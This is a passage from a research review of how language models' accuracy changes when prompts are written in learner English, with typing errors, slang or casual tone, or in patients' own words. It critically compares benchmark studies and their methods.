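Liu and colleagues tested whether models that cope with bad grammar and typing errors separately also cope with both at once. They gave four models each question in four versions: clean, ESL-style, with typing errors, and ESL-style with typing errors added afterwards. The correct answer and the scoring method stayed the same, so the drops in score are comparable. The ESL-style questions came in eight forms, one each for speakers of Arabic, French, German, Japanese, Mandarin, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish.

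The table gives the absolute drop from ESL-style rewriting, averaged over the eight first languages, followed by the drop from typing errors at *r* = 0.7.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (out of 100) | 19.6 / 5.8 | 20.2 / 6.6 | 21.5 / 19.1 | 19.4 / 18.8 |
| IFEval (out of 100) | 14.1 / 25.5 | 0.6 / 19.2 | 6.5 / 13.3 | 5.8 / 18.3 |
| AlpacaFarm (out of 100) | 6.4 / 0.9 | 9.4 / 8.1 | 5.4 / 5.3 | 9.6 / 11.5 |
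| MT-Bench (out of 5) | 0.47 / 0.22 | 0.19 / 0.24 | 0.29 / 0.52 | 0.30 / 0.47 |

GPT-5.2's score on the GSM8K maths problems fell from 96.8% to an average of 77.2% when the questions were rewritten in the style of people who speak English as a second language. It scored lowest on Arabic-style questions (71.7%) and highest on French-style ones (87.4%). The rewriting lowered the score by more than three times as many points as heavy typing errors did, even though the typing errors look much worse on the page.

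On IFEval, the instruction-following benchmark, the order was reversed for all four models, probably because typing errors, unlike missing articles, can damage words that the scoring program looks for. ESL-style rewriting lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's score by only 0.6 points. GPT-5.2 lost 14.1, the most of the four, despite its high score on the clean prompts.

Performance fell less on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, than on GSM8K or MMLU. The researchers rewrote only the questions and left the answer options unchanged. HellaSwag's options are whole continuations, so they give the model plenty of unaltered text, while GSM8K problems have no options.

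The MT-Bench losses are the least certain, because the small human audit described in the previous section found that the LLM judge scored replies to clean queries too generously. A bias of that size would add 0.40 points to the measured ESL-style drop, more than the whole drop for three of the four models. The human graders scored replies to ESL-style queries higher than replies to clean ones (3.92 against 3.29), although the two samples covered different questions. MT-Bench is therefore weak evidence that learners' grammar makes models' conversational replies worse.

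### A ceiling on the maths scores

Heavy typing errors lowered the two small models' GSM8K scores by about three times as many points as the two large models' scores, but ESL-style rewriting lowered all four scores by 19 to 22 points. These similar losses suggest that the rewriting may have made some problems unanswerable, which would lower every model's score regardless of ability. If the difficulty lay in reading the grammar, the stronger models should have lost fewer points.

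Lee and colleagues, who built the rewriting software, tested seven other models on GSM8K and found effects in the same direction. The table compares three of those models with GPT-5.2. All the variants are at level A, the most basic level of English.

| Model | Clean | Arabic | Portuguese | Russian | Japanese | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 96.4 | 70.8 | 70.1 | 73.4 | 79.5 | 86.3 |
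| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.1 | 70.2 | 70.4 | 74.7 | 80.0 | 86.1 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 96.1 | 70.2 | 70.1 | 73.7 | 79.9 | 86.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 96.8 | 71.7 | 72.1 | 75.6 | 80.6 | 87.4 |

Models from three companies score within about two points of one another in each column, and their scores rise and fall together by about 16 points across columns. We would expect this if roughly a quarter of the Arabic-style problems and a tenth of the French-style ones no longer had their original answer. The models could also share a weakness, since companies train them on similar text. Results for individual questions would help to distinguish these explanations. If strong models all fail the same problems and people cannot solve them either, the fault is in the rewriting.

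The same idea gives a rough estimate of each model's own sensitivity. Suppose GPT-5.2's entire loss came from damaged problems. Rewriting would then have spoiled about 20% of the problems it could otherwise solve. If the other models lost the same 20%, about 1 point of DeepSeek's loss and about 4 points each of Qwen's and LLaMA's would remain unexplained. These estimates are low, because GPT-5.2 may have lost some points to the grammar itself.

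The software automatically checks after every edit that the meaning is preserved, and mistakes in this check may explain why so many damaged questions got through. When people reviewed 200 of the edits it had accepted, 83.6% had preserved the meaning. A typical ESL-style question goes through two or three edits. If each edit has an 83.6% chance of being harmless, about 70% of questions keep their meaning after two edits and 58% after three. That is close to the 60% to 73% that Liu and colleagues found when they checked finished variants by hand. It also helps to explain why Lee and colleagues reported a much better figure, 23 valid outputs in a sample of 25.

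The damage is even clearer on WinoGrande. Each item is a sentence with a blank and two possible fillers, and the right choice can depend on a single small word. In "Ann borrowed a coat from Sue because ___ was cold" (an invented example), dropping "from" makes it unclear who had the coat. The seven models scored between 70.5% and 91.1% on the clean items, but between 38.5% and 47.3% on the level A variants, where guessing would score 50%. Confusing grammar alone should not make a model do worse than guessing, so the rewritten sentences must often have pointed to the wrong filler or led to replies that the scoring program could not match to either one.

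Lee and colleagues also rewrote the problems in 18 regional dialects, a useful control because they used the same software and models. A dialect version might read "There's 66 fishs in the fish tank", which is non-standard but keeps all the facts. The dialect rewriting skips the step that replaces advanced vocabulary and makes fewer edits, averaging 1.67 per question against 2.48 for ESL-style rewriting on a set of science questions. On GSM8K, the seven models' scores fell by an average of only 2 points with the dialects, compared with about 19 for level A. Non-standard grammar alone therefore seems to do little harm to performance on maths problems.

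Liu and colleagues limited answers to closed questions to 100 tokens, which can cut a model off before it gives the number, but this probably isn't the main cause of the GSM8K losses. Lee and colleagues tested o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, among others. These two models reason at length before answering and could hardly have scored 96% under such a tight limit, yet their scores fell to almost the same level as GPT-5.2's.

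The differences between first languages should be read with similar caution. Lee and colleagues suggest that models do worse with Arabic-style and Turkish-style English partly because their training data contains less Arabic and Turkish. They also report larger losses for languages that English speakers find hard to learn. Neither explanation fits Spanish and Portuguese well. Both languages are common online and fairly close to English, but models scored about as badly on their GSM8K variants as on the Arabic ones. The rewriting itself may explain more of the differences, because each first language has its own list of grammatical changes and some lists may damage more questions than others. These scores are therefore poor evidence that models work better for French speakers than for Spanish speakers.

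### Grammar and typing errors together

Real messages often contain several kinds of error. To compare the combined loss with the separate ones, Liu and colleagues calculate an interaction score:

interaction score = (drop from ESL-style rewriting + drop from typing errors) − drop from both together

For GPT-5.2 on GSM8K, with Arabic-style rewriting and typing errors at *r* = 0.7, the scores were:

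| Version | Score | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.8 | – |
| ESL-style only | 71.7 | 25.1 |
| Typing errors only | 91.0 | 5.8 |
| Both | 64.6 | 32.2 |

The interaction score is 25.1 + 5.8 − 32.2 = −1.3 points. A negative score means that the two kinds of noise together do more damage than the sum of their separate effects, and a positive score means they do less. At zero, the effects are additive.

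Typing errors lowered GPT-5.2's performance by 5.8 points when the grammar was clean and by 7.1 when it was Arabic-style, which is the same difference of 1.3. When the interaction score is close to zero, bad grammar lowers the typing-error curve without making it much steeper, so correcting the spelling recovers about as many points whether or not the grammar is good.

On GSM8K, the effects were very close to additive. Across 96 combinations of model, first language and error rate, the interaction score averaged about 0.1 points and stayed between −3.1 and +4.0. Liu and colleagues report a standard deviation of 5.7 points, but their published scores give about 1.5, so the result is more consistent than their summary suggests.

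| Benchmark | Average interaction score | Variation between models |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | about +3 points | LLaMA +11.2, the others between 0 and +1.3 |
| HellaSwag | +0.9 points | not reported |
| GSM8K | +0.1 points | small |
| IFEval | +1.0 points | not reported |
| AlpacaFarm | −1.8 points | from −2.7 (GPT-5.2) to −0.8 (DeepSeek) |
| MT-Bench | −0.03 out of 5 | from −0.15 (DeepSeek) to +0.12 (Qwen) |

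Liu and colleagues describe the combined effect of different kinds of noise on MMLU scores as less than additive, but this is almost entirely due to LLaMA-3-8B. One possible reason is that MMLU questions have four options, so a weak model that has already fallen close to the guessing score of 25% can't fall much further when a second kind of noise is added.

AlpacaFarm was the only benchmark where all four models had a negative average. LLaMA lost 9.6 points from ESL-style rewriting and 11.5 from typing errors at *r* = 0.7, but 24.4 from both together, 3.3 more than the sum. The MT-Bench scores are too uncertain to interpret. If the judge's biases found in the audit applied to all four versions, they would add about 0.7 to the interaction score, far more than any reported score.

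Whether a result counts as additive also depends on the scale. On GSM8K in the Arabic setting, LLaMA's interaction score at *r* = 0.7 is +1.5 points, meaning that ESL-style wording and typing errors together lowered its score by 1.5 points less than the sum of their separate effects. In proportional terms, however, the combination was worse than expected. Typing errors alone left LLaMA with 76% of its clean score. The same proportion of its ESL-style score of 54.5 would be 41.2, but it scored 37.2 with both. Liu and colleagues treat the interaction score as a description of the results, not as evidence of how models process errors, partly because scores have upper and lower limits.

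For closed questions, adding the two separate drops gives a reasonable estimate of the combined drop for most models. But it overestimates LLaMA's loss on MMLU by about 11 points, so it can't fully replace a direct test.

### Requests for help with writing

In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens studied common chatbot requests that have no single right answer, such as writing emails, summaries and stories. They started with about 174,000 real first messages to chatbots, in English and Chinese. They then had a model translate Chinese requests into English at controlled levels of fluency, which produced FABLE, a dataset of 190,911 variants.

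The levels come from a marking scheme that teachers use for essays by learners of English. It has five dimensions, each with four levels from "very poor" to "excellent":

- **Content:** whether the ideas are relevant and developed
- **Organization:** whether they are in a logical order
- **Vocabulary:** range and choice of words
- **Language use:** grammar and sentence construction
- **Mechanics:** spelling, punctuation, capital letters and layout

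A variant can be strong on one dimension and weak on another. For one request, the version at the lowest level on every dimension begins "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate". In the version at the highest level, the friend "is going to introduce Chinese cuisine to classmates".

The researchers gave the same 5,000 variants to 34 open-weight models. An LLM judge rated each reply from 1 to 5 and saw a good translation of the original request instead of the variant, so poor wording could not mislead it about what the user wanted. The researchers then fitted this equation:

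quality = constant + *b*₁ × content + *b*₂ × vocabulary + *b*₃ × language use + *b*₄ × mechanics + *b*₅ × log₁₀(model size) + other terms

The other terms adjust for request length, reply length and differences between model families. The researchers left out organization because it overlapped too much with the other dimensions.

One extra level on a single fluency dimension added between 0.04 and 0.14 points of quality, less than the roughly 0.21 points added by making the model ten times larger. But the four dimensions tend to improve together, and if their effects add up, one extra level on all of them would add between 0.26 and 0.46 points, more than the tenfold increase in size. This reflects the modest benefit of size on these tasks more than a large effect of fluency, since even 0.46 points is a limited gain on a five-point scale.

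Content and mechanics had the largest effects, and vocabulary and grammar had smaller ones. The researchers suggest that content and mechanics determine how clear a request is, and that better grammar adds little once the request is understandable.

They also compared pairs of requests with similar meanings but different levels of fluency, using three smaller models. Content, vocabulary and mechanics still had positive effects, organization had almost none, and the coefficient for grammar was negative. The negative coefficient is more likely to be a statistical artefact than evidence that better grammar led to worse replies when the other four dimensions stayed the same. Requests with good grammar usually have good spelling and organization too, so there are few cases where these dimensions differ, and the regression may attribute the effect of one to another. The paired analysis included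 organization, which the researchers had dropped from the main analysis because of this overlap.

They conclude that surface mistakes matter less than the higher-level qualities of a request. The results support this only in part. Mechanics (mostly spelling and punctuation) was one of the two strongest predictors of quality, while vocabulary, which they count as a higher-level quality, was one of the two weakest. Organization was missing from the main analysis and had almost no effect in the paired one.

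Models rarely copied users' spelling and grammar mistakes into their replies, but requests with weaker content, organization and vocabulary got replies that were weaker in the same ways. A misspelled request can therefore get a correctly spelled reply that is still less useful.

The effect also isn't purely one of wording. At the lowest fluency level, the instructions to the translating model called for vague, off-topic or insufficient ideas, so a translated request may be missing facts that the original contained. People who checked 100 translations rated them 4.13 out of 5 on average for preserving the meaning, and the ratings had little connection with fluency level, but a sample that small could miss a moderate connection.

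The automatic scores add more uncertainty. The judge's ratings of reply quality had a correlation of 0.55 with the average of two human graders. Random errors in these ratings would mostly average out over so many replies, but a consistent bias toward a certain style would not. If models reply to simpler requests in simpler language, and the judge rates elaborate language higher, the effect of fluency will look larger than it is. Another model scored fluency, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.47 with learners' known proficiency. Noise in a predictor tends to shrink its estimated effect, so the true effect of grammar could be larger than reported. FABLE is therefore good evidence that clearer requests get somewhat better replies, but weaker evidence about which part of fluency is responsible.

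### Small edits to a sentence

Much lighter changes produced much smaller effects. In *PARSE*, a master's thesis at York University in Toronto, Lacalamita (2026) tested rules that each make one kind of grammatical change, such as dropping "the", "is" or a preposition. These constructions are common in dialects and informal English, and Lacalamita does not regard them as errors. The three models tested, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and DeepSeek LLM (7 billion), are all small or old by current standards.

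In the first test, the models received 200 requests for film recommendations. Lacalamita applied seven grammar rules in every combination, which gave 127 variants of each request, and compared the films recommended for each variant with those for the clean version. In the second test, the models rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it would be to share a student's information in each of 1,411 situations. The table shows the range of effects for individual rules.

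| Outcome | Model | Grammar rules | Typing-error rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in films' average rating (out of 10) | GPT-4o-mini | −0.01 to +0.01 | −0.01 to +0.04 |
| | Llama 3.2 | +0.01 to +0.03 | +0.05 to +0.63 |
| Increase in films' number of votes | GPT-4o-mini | 2% to 5% | 1% to 18% |
| | Llama 3.2 | 12% to 19% | 17% to 394% |
| Privacy ratings that changed | GPT-4o-mini | 7% to 13% | 12% to 43% |
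| | Llama 3.2 | 10% to 28% | 42% to 91% |

Lacalamita also sent each clean film request ten times to see how much the answers varied by chance. The grammar effects on ratings were about the size of this variation or smaller. Vote counts, a measure of popularity, shifted more. With Llama 3.2, all seven grammar rules led to better-known films, by two to three times the chance variation. The average rating can therefore stay the same while the list of films changes.

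The privacy ratings look more fragile, with up to 28% changing after a small edit. But Lacalamita did not repeat the clean queries in this test, so some of those changes may be due to chance. The grammar rules did not shift ratings in a consistent direction. Dropping "is" made Llama 3.2's ratings 0.44 points more permissive, while dropping prepositions made them 0.06 points stricter. Typing errors usually made ratings stricter. The DeepSeek results are too incomplete to be useful, because the model gave a usable rating for only 207 of the 1,411 clean situations.

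Lacalamita concludes that the amount of altered text predicts the effect better than the kind of change. That is plausible, but the test can't separate the two effects, because the typing-error rules altered more text than the grammar rules and also broke words into unfamiliar tokens. A better test would compare heavy grammatical changes with very light typing errors, but the thesis used only one intensity of typing error.

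Neither test measures correctness. A film recommendation has no right answer, and a changed privacy rating could be better or worse than the original. The thesis shows that small grammatical changes often have little effect on a model's output, but it does not show how many factual questions a model would get wrong.

### Why the results disagree

Lost content best explains the largest declines. It accounts for the common ceiling on GSM8K, the worse-than-guessing scores on WinoGrande and the failure rate in the human checks. It also explains why prompts by real people give such different results. When Reusens and colleagues collected prompts from native and non-native speakers, no model's accuracy differed by more than one point between the groups on tasks with a correct answer. On text-generation tasks, the results tended to favour the non-native writers. People who write imperfect English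 still know what they want to ask and usually try to keep the important words, whereas software that deletes a preposition does so whether or not the question depends on it.

The amount of rewriting also matters, but its effect is hard to separate from that of lost content because each extra edit could damage the question. Dropping an article has almost no effect, a regional dialect lowers GSM8K scores by about 2 points, and a level A rewrite with simplified vocabulary lowers them by about 19. This order fits both explanations. The GSM8K scores from Lee and colleagues also give a rough degradation curve. The seven models averaged about 95% on clean problems, 79% at level B and 75% at level A. Most of the drop occurs between the clean problems and the milder rewrite, as we would expect if putting a question through the rewriting software did more harm than the difference between the two levels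 of English.

Task type explains less of the decline than the averages reported by Lee and colleagues suggest. They found that ESL-style rewriting lowered scores by 22.6% on reasoning benchmarks and 10.9% on knowledge benchmarks, and concluded that reasoning is more sensitive to language. Without WinoGrande, one of their three reasoning benchmarks, the average loss on reasoning is about 13 points, close to the loss on knowledge. The remaining gap may exist because a maths problem depends on every quantity and relationship in the text, while a knowledge question often contains several clues to the same answer. Errors in instructions can have even less effect. In the translation tests by Schmidtová and colleagues, learner-like phrasing of the instruction had no consistent effect, provided that the names of the languages and the passage were intact.

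When grammatical errors leave the question intact, a loss of about 0 to 2 points is therefore a more realistic estimate for capable models on questions with a definite answer than the 20-point loss on GSM8K. This estimate comes mainly from dialect rewrites and from prompts by people with fairly good English. Beginners may leave out more of the information needed to answer their questions. The best test would be to collect beginners' own questions, ask them in their first language what they meant, and use a careful translation of their explanation as the clean query.

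## Colloquial wording, slang and patients' own words

Colloquial wording can mean a casual tone, slang, or everyday words in place of technical ones. The query "hey quick q, is ibuprofen ok w high blood pressure lol" is casual, but its important words are all standard. "Is ibuprofen ok after some lean?" depends on one slang word, "lean", which means a drink containing the opioid codeine. "Is ibuprofen ok with my water tablets?" uses an everyday name for diuretics, drugs that make the body get rid of water. Researchers often change more than one of these at once, so it can be hard to tell which one lowered a model's score.

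### Casual tone

In the tests by Hu and colleagues, casual spoken wording lowered scores by about 7%, even when the rewriting kept the question intact. Of 30 combinations of model and benchmark, 21 had a statistically significant drop and one had a significant rise. The largest drop was 20.3 points, for Qwen3-8B on the HumanEval programming problems. Scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, held up fairly well. The losses also appeared on newer versions of the maths problems, so they don't depend on models having memorised the original wording.

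Part of this loss came from fillers such as "um" and "like". When Hu and colleagues added only fillers to the clean questions, the Llama model's score fell to 54.9, almost the same as its score with the full casual rewrite (54.7). In other models, fillers alone caused part of the drop, though Phi-4's score barely changed. People say "um" far more often than they type it, so 7% is probably too high for casual typing. In the translation prompts of Schmidtová and colleagues, typed shorthand had a less consistent effect than misspellings.

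Politeness is another part of tone, and its effect differs between models. *Mind Your Tone* (2026) tested four models on questions with a single right answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst when the tone was neutral, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did best with polite and other moderate wording. No single tone is therefore best for every model. The paper suggests that different phrasings trigger different modes of reasoning, but it did not test this.

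### Slang that a model has to know

Slang tests a model's vocabulary as well as its tolerance for informal style. In *Far Out*, Dilsiz, Srirag and Joshi (2026) tested seven small models on 377 phrases from Australian and Indian English, such as "prepone" (to move an event to an earlier time). They took example sentences from Urban Dictionary and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 1,492 more. They blanked out the slang and asked each model to restore it.

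Models restored the exact phrase 2% of the time, or 4% when the prompt asked for slang from the right country. Given four options, they chose correctly 49% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They did better with Indian slang (54%) than with Australian slang (44%).

The 2% figure is weak evidence of whether models understand slang. For example, "wow" fits as well as "far out" in "___, I can't believe how much that concert ticket cost!", but only "far out" counted as correct. Native speakers reviewed 120 of the worst answers from one model. Most often, it had kept some of the meaning or tone but used a more general phrase, expressed a related idea or misread the situation. The 49% is better evidence of a weakness, because the wrong options were random slang phrases that should often have been easy to rule out. However, the largest model tested had only 8 billion parameters, so the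 leading models may do much better.

To answer a query that contains slang, a model has to understand the slang but doesn't have to produce it. *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* (Denitto and Savoldi, 2026) tests this understanding by asking four models to define terms used in LGBTQ communities. The researchers collected 1,024 sentences containing such terms. In the hardest condition, the prompt gave only the term. In the easiest, it also gave a sentence containing the term and identified the term as queer slang. The researchers checked 50 definitions by hand for each of two models in both conditions.

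| Model | Information given | Correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Term only | 70% | 4% | 26% |
| | Sentence and label | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Term only | 64% | 8% | 28% |
| | Sentence and label | 90% | 10% | 0% |

Many of the failures without context involved words with a common everyday meaning. A model that sees only "bear" will usually describe the animal, not a large, hairy gay man, which is a reasonable answer to an unclear question. 58% of the Urban Dictionary sentences that the researchers first collected used the listed words in an unrelated sense. Context also helped with rare words. Neither model could define "lesbotorium" without context, but both worked out its meaning from a sentence.

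The manual check changed the sentence and the label together, so it can't separate their effects. Real users usually supply a sentence but rarely say they are using slang, so their results could be somewhat worse than the 90% to 100% in the table. The automatic scores were little help here. One of them, which compares the meaning of a definition with a reference, stayed between 0.85 and 0.86 for every model and condition, even though accuracy differed widely in the manual check.

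Models can also recognise ambiguous slang in messy real posts. In *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media*, Carpenter, Samori and colleagues (2026) collected 5,895 Twitter posts containing "smack", which can mean heroin. Only 28 were about opioids. GPT-5 found 25 of them and flagged five others, all of which the human labeller was unsure about. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 27 but flagged 45 others.

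To simulate slang that appeared after the models were trained, Carpenter and colleagues replaced eight terms with Pokémon names in 80 posts about opioids and 80 unrelated posts that used the same terms. The table gives recall, the share of opioid posts that a model found, and precision, the share of flagged posts that were about opioids.

| | Original slang | Invented slang |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% to 100% | 78.4% on average |
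| Recall | at least 80% | 58.7% on average |
| Precision | at least 83% | 98.1% on average |

A model that sorted at least 90% of the 160 posts correctly made at most 16 mistakes, which sets the minimum recall and precision for the original slang. With invented slang, the four models missed about 33 of the 80 opioid posts on average but seldom labeled other posts as opioid-related, so they usually did not treat an unfamiliar noun as a drug name.

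Pokémon names may be harder for models than new words, because the names already have a meaning and a model could misread a post as being about the game. Real slang poses the same problem when it reuses a common word, such as "blues" for oxycodone pills.

These results suggest why unfamiliar slang hurts performance more than a casual tone does. A model can ignore "hey" and "lol" because they add little to a question, but an unfamiliar slang term often replaces the word that the answer depends on. If a model hasn't learned what "lean" means, the rest of "Is ibuprofen ok after some lean?" does little to clarify it, since "some lean" could be a food or an exercise. Adding "the cough syrup stuff" would provide enough context. The decline should therefore depend less on how many slang words a query contains than on whether the model has learned the important ones or can infer them. It should also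 be greatest for slang that emerged after the model's training data ends.

The size of this difference is uncertain. Carpenter and colleagues measured how well models sorted posts, while Hu and colleagues measured how well models answered questions, so the two losses are not on the same scale. A degradation curve for slang would also require putting slang into questions and grading the answers, which the slang studies did not do.

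### Everyday words for medical terms

Models have seen most everyday medical terms many times, so these terms should cause less trouble than new slang. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* tested this by replacing technical terms with everyday equivalents from the Consumer Health Vocabulary, a dictionary that links the two. In a separate test, it added a false health claim to each prompt, with a warning that the claim lacked evidence. Four small models answered 100 questions from each of three datasets.

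The everyday words lowered accuracy by an average of 1.4 points, and the false claims lowered it by 7.2. The table gives the average absolute drop for each dataset, calculated from the four models' scores.

| Dataset | Everyday words | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA (questions about medical research) | 1.5 points | 5.8 points |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 2.3 points | 3.5 points |
| Posts about COVID-19 vaccines | 0.5 points | 12.3 points |

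The large overall gap between 1.4 and 7.2 comes mostly from the vaccine posts, where the model had to decide whether the writer supported vaccination. A false claim about vaccines is distracting in that task. On the medical exam questions, which are closest to a patient describing symptoms, the two changes lowered performance by similar amounts.

Individual exam results are uncertain because each model answered only 100 questions. The 2.3-point average also hides some clear failures. On a question about a patient with lupus and a blood clot, two of the four models switched from the right answer to a wrong one after the rewriting replaced the names of blood tests. The paper suggests that the models could no longer match the question to the answer options. For PubMedQA, the rewriting changed only the question and left the technical terms in the accompanying research summary, so those results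 probably understate the effect. No clinicians answered the questions in either form.

### Whole accounts in a patient's voice

Besides using their own words for clinical terms, patients mention their work and family, use metaphors and tell events in their own order. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) studied this kind of account by having Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite retell 1,000 MedQA cases in three voices. One was clinical, one described the illness through money and work problems, and one through family, tradition and bodily metaphor. Twelve open-weight models with 3 to 24 billion parameters then chose an answer from the usual MedQA options.

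| Version | Average length | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical voice | 117 words | 63.5% |
| Patient's voice, money and work | 261 words | 54.6% |
| Patient's voice, family and tradition | 301 words | 53.1% |

Every model did worse when the cases were written in patients' voices. Accuracy fell by 9.6 points on average, which means about 26% more wrong answers. In one case, the clinical version stated that a patient with dementia had no hallucinations. In the family-and-tradition version, the patient said, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there". Eight of 11 models correctly diagnosed Pick's disease from the clinical version. When given the patient's version, 8 of 11 chose Lewy body dementia, which is known for causing hallucinations. They apparently treated the mention of spirits as a symptom even though the patient had denied seeing any.

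The rewriting seems to have removed few facts. A separate model checked every retelling against the original, and three physicians reviewed 300 retellings without finding a missing or altered fact. But the physicians did not try to answer the questions, so we don't know how much worse a doctor would do with the patients' versions.

The versions differed in more than voice, so Singh and colleagues tested several other explanations:

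- **Missing age:** Almost every clinical version gave the patient's age as a number, but only about half of the patient versions did. When both patient versions gave a number, the drop was still 8.5 points.
- **Added details:** According to one LLM judge, about 80% or more of the patient versions contained at least one new detail that could matter, such as a home remedy. The drop did not grow with the number of these details. On the 106 questions with an explicit age and at most one added detail per version, it was 6.5 points.
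- **Lost facts:** In 84 cases, the generator had copied the entire original text after the patient's money-and-work account. The drop was still 6.8 points, although the model had every original sentence in front of it.

Length is harder to rule out. The drop was about the same for the shorter and longer halves of the retellings, but even the shorter patient versions were usually much longer than the clinical ones. This comparison therefore can't show what would happen if a patient told the same story in 117 words. The generator also used a more random setting for the patient versions and wrote them in the first person, while the clinical versions were in the third. A long, neutral account written with the same settings would help separate these effects. Singh and colleagues did not include one, so they describe their result as sensitivity to these particular retellings.

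There is some evidence that models overlook facts in the patients' accounts. When the models summarised each version as a clinical case, their summaries kept 96% of the facts from the clinical voice but only 84% and 81% from the two patient voices, according to an LLM judge.

### A graded test of rambling accounts

Singh and colleagues compare two kinds of account but don't vary their difficulty. *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (Mama, Sheri and colleagues, 2025) introduces a graded version called the Noisy Diagnostic Benchmark. A language model turned each set of symptoms into three descriptions, one with no noise, one with medium noise and one with heavy noise. The researchers produced 3,600 of these triplets, trained three models on clean descriptions and tested how often they named the right disease.

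| Noise level | BERT | ClinicalBERT | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| Medium | 86.7% | 83.8% | 92.5% |
| Heavy | 79.2% | 86.2% | 87.1% |

BERT and Flan-T5 declined at both steps, while ClinicalBERT recovered slightly at the highest level. All three are small models of an older kind that learned the task only from clean text. Part of the drop may come from the unfamiliar style of writing, which would affect a chatbot trained on all kinds of text less. The results are therefore a poor guide to how steeply a modern chatbot would decline.

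The noise levels also change several things at once. Medium-noise descriptions had 80 to 220 words and heavy-noise ones had 150 to 390, while the clean description in the paper's example has 26. The patient in that example has psoriasis, a skin disease. The clean version mentions sensitive skin and dented nails. The heavy version adds terrible itching, hives, pollen and a new cat, all of which could suggest an allergy. A model that changes its diagnosis may be responding to this new evidence rather than misunderstanding informal speech.

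### Emotional tone and medical advice

In three related papers, a research group at MIT studied the advice that models give, not just their diagnoses. The models made yes-or-no decisions about whether a patient should manage at home, see a clinician in person, or have a test, referral or other medical resource. The researchers rewrote patients' messages in an "uncertain" style, with words such as "maybe", and a "colorful" style, with expressions such as "wow" and "really". The colorful style mainly changes the tone, since it does not require replacing medical terms with everyday words.

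Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, gave messages from cancer patients and Reddit users to four models, including GPT-4. They sent the original messages several times to measure how often the advice changed by chance, then subtracted that rate. The table shows how much more often the advice changed after the messages were rewritten.

| Change to the message | Manage at home | See a clinician | Test or other resource |
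|---|---|---|---|
| Colorful tone | 12.9 points | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 points | 1.8 points | 1.5 points |
| All capital letters | 5.4 points | 2.1 points | 1.0 points |

Colorful tone had the largest effect of the nine changes tested. Putting the message in capitals, which leaves every word intact, also changed the advice about managing at home, so some of the effect of colorful tone may come from a general sensitivity to any change in the text.

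Advice can change without getting worse. Clinicians' answers to the original messages were available for 80% of the cancer cases and 60% of the Reddit cases. With these answers as the reference, colorful tone increased the rate of wrongly telling patients to manage at home by 5.9 points, but rewriting did not change overall accuracy. Clinicians did not see the rewritten messages, so the study can't show whether they would have changed their advice too.

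The second paper added that comparison. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, gave 800 texts to four models and 36 medical students. Three students read each text, and no student saw two versions of the same case. The researchers concluded that changes in style and gender affected the models more than the students. They based this on mutual information, which measures how well the answer to the original text predicts the answer to the rewritten one:

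mutual information = Σ *P*(*a*, *b*) × ln[*P*(*a*, *b*) ÷ (*P*(*a*) × *P*(*b*))]

Here *a* is the answer to the original, *b* is the answer to the rewrite, and the sum covers all four combinations of yes and no.

This measure can make a stable model look unstable if the model nearly always gives the same answer. A model that recommends managing at home in 2% of cases and never changes its answer would have a mutual information of about 0.10. Students who recommend it in 40% of cases and change a fifth of their answers would score about 0.18, which looks more stable. This problem applies here because the models almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended a test or other resource. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that models are more sensitive to style than people are. On the other hand, different students read the two versions, which should have made the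 students look less consistent than they were.

The students changed their recommendations more than the models did when an AI system turned a case into a conversation or a summary. The students recommended fewer tests and more care at home. These formats can hide or play down clinical details, so the students may have been reacting sensibly to a case that seemed milder.

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy against physicians' judgments, which is easier to interpret. Ten physicians read original and rewritten cases, and the majority view of three physicians on the original served as the correct answer. GPT-4o agreed with it on 91.7% of the original cases, slightly more often than individual physicians did (90.5%). When the cases were rewritten in a colorful tone, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10.1 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.9. MedGemma-27B,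 a medical model, had the lowest accuracy on the originals, but it lost no more than 3.6 points under any change.

Because a rewrite could have changed the case enough to justify different advice, the researchers kept only the cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same. They averaged the results over four changes, two to tone and two to the patient's gender. GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points, Llama-3.3-70B lost 3.5, Qwen2.5-32B lost 13.0 and DeepSeek-R1-32B lost 14.2. MedGemma lost only 1.3. This is good evidence that some models change their advice when the case does not justify it.

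The result is weaker evidence that physicians are more stable. Their average accuracy rose by 0.8 points on these cases, but the researchers had chosen cases where the physicians' majority view did not change. Choosing cases where GPT-4o's advice stayed the same would make GPT-4o look stable too.

The direction of the errors also differs between the papers. In *The Medium is the Message*, rewriting tended to make models recommend less care. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and rewriting often made this worse. The papers used different models and prompts, so tone probably makes advice less reliable without consistently shifting it toward more or less care.

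### Why the medical results differ

| Study | Change to the text | Outcome | Result | Clinicians tested on the same texts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* | Everyday medical terms | Accuracy | 1.4-point drop | No |
| Singh and colleagues | Whole account in a patient's voice | Accuracy | 9.6-point drop | No, but physicians checked the facts |
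| Mama and colleagues | Long, rambling account | Accuracy | 10- to 19-point drop at heavy noise | No |
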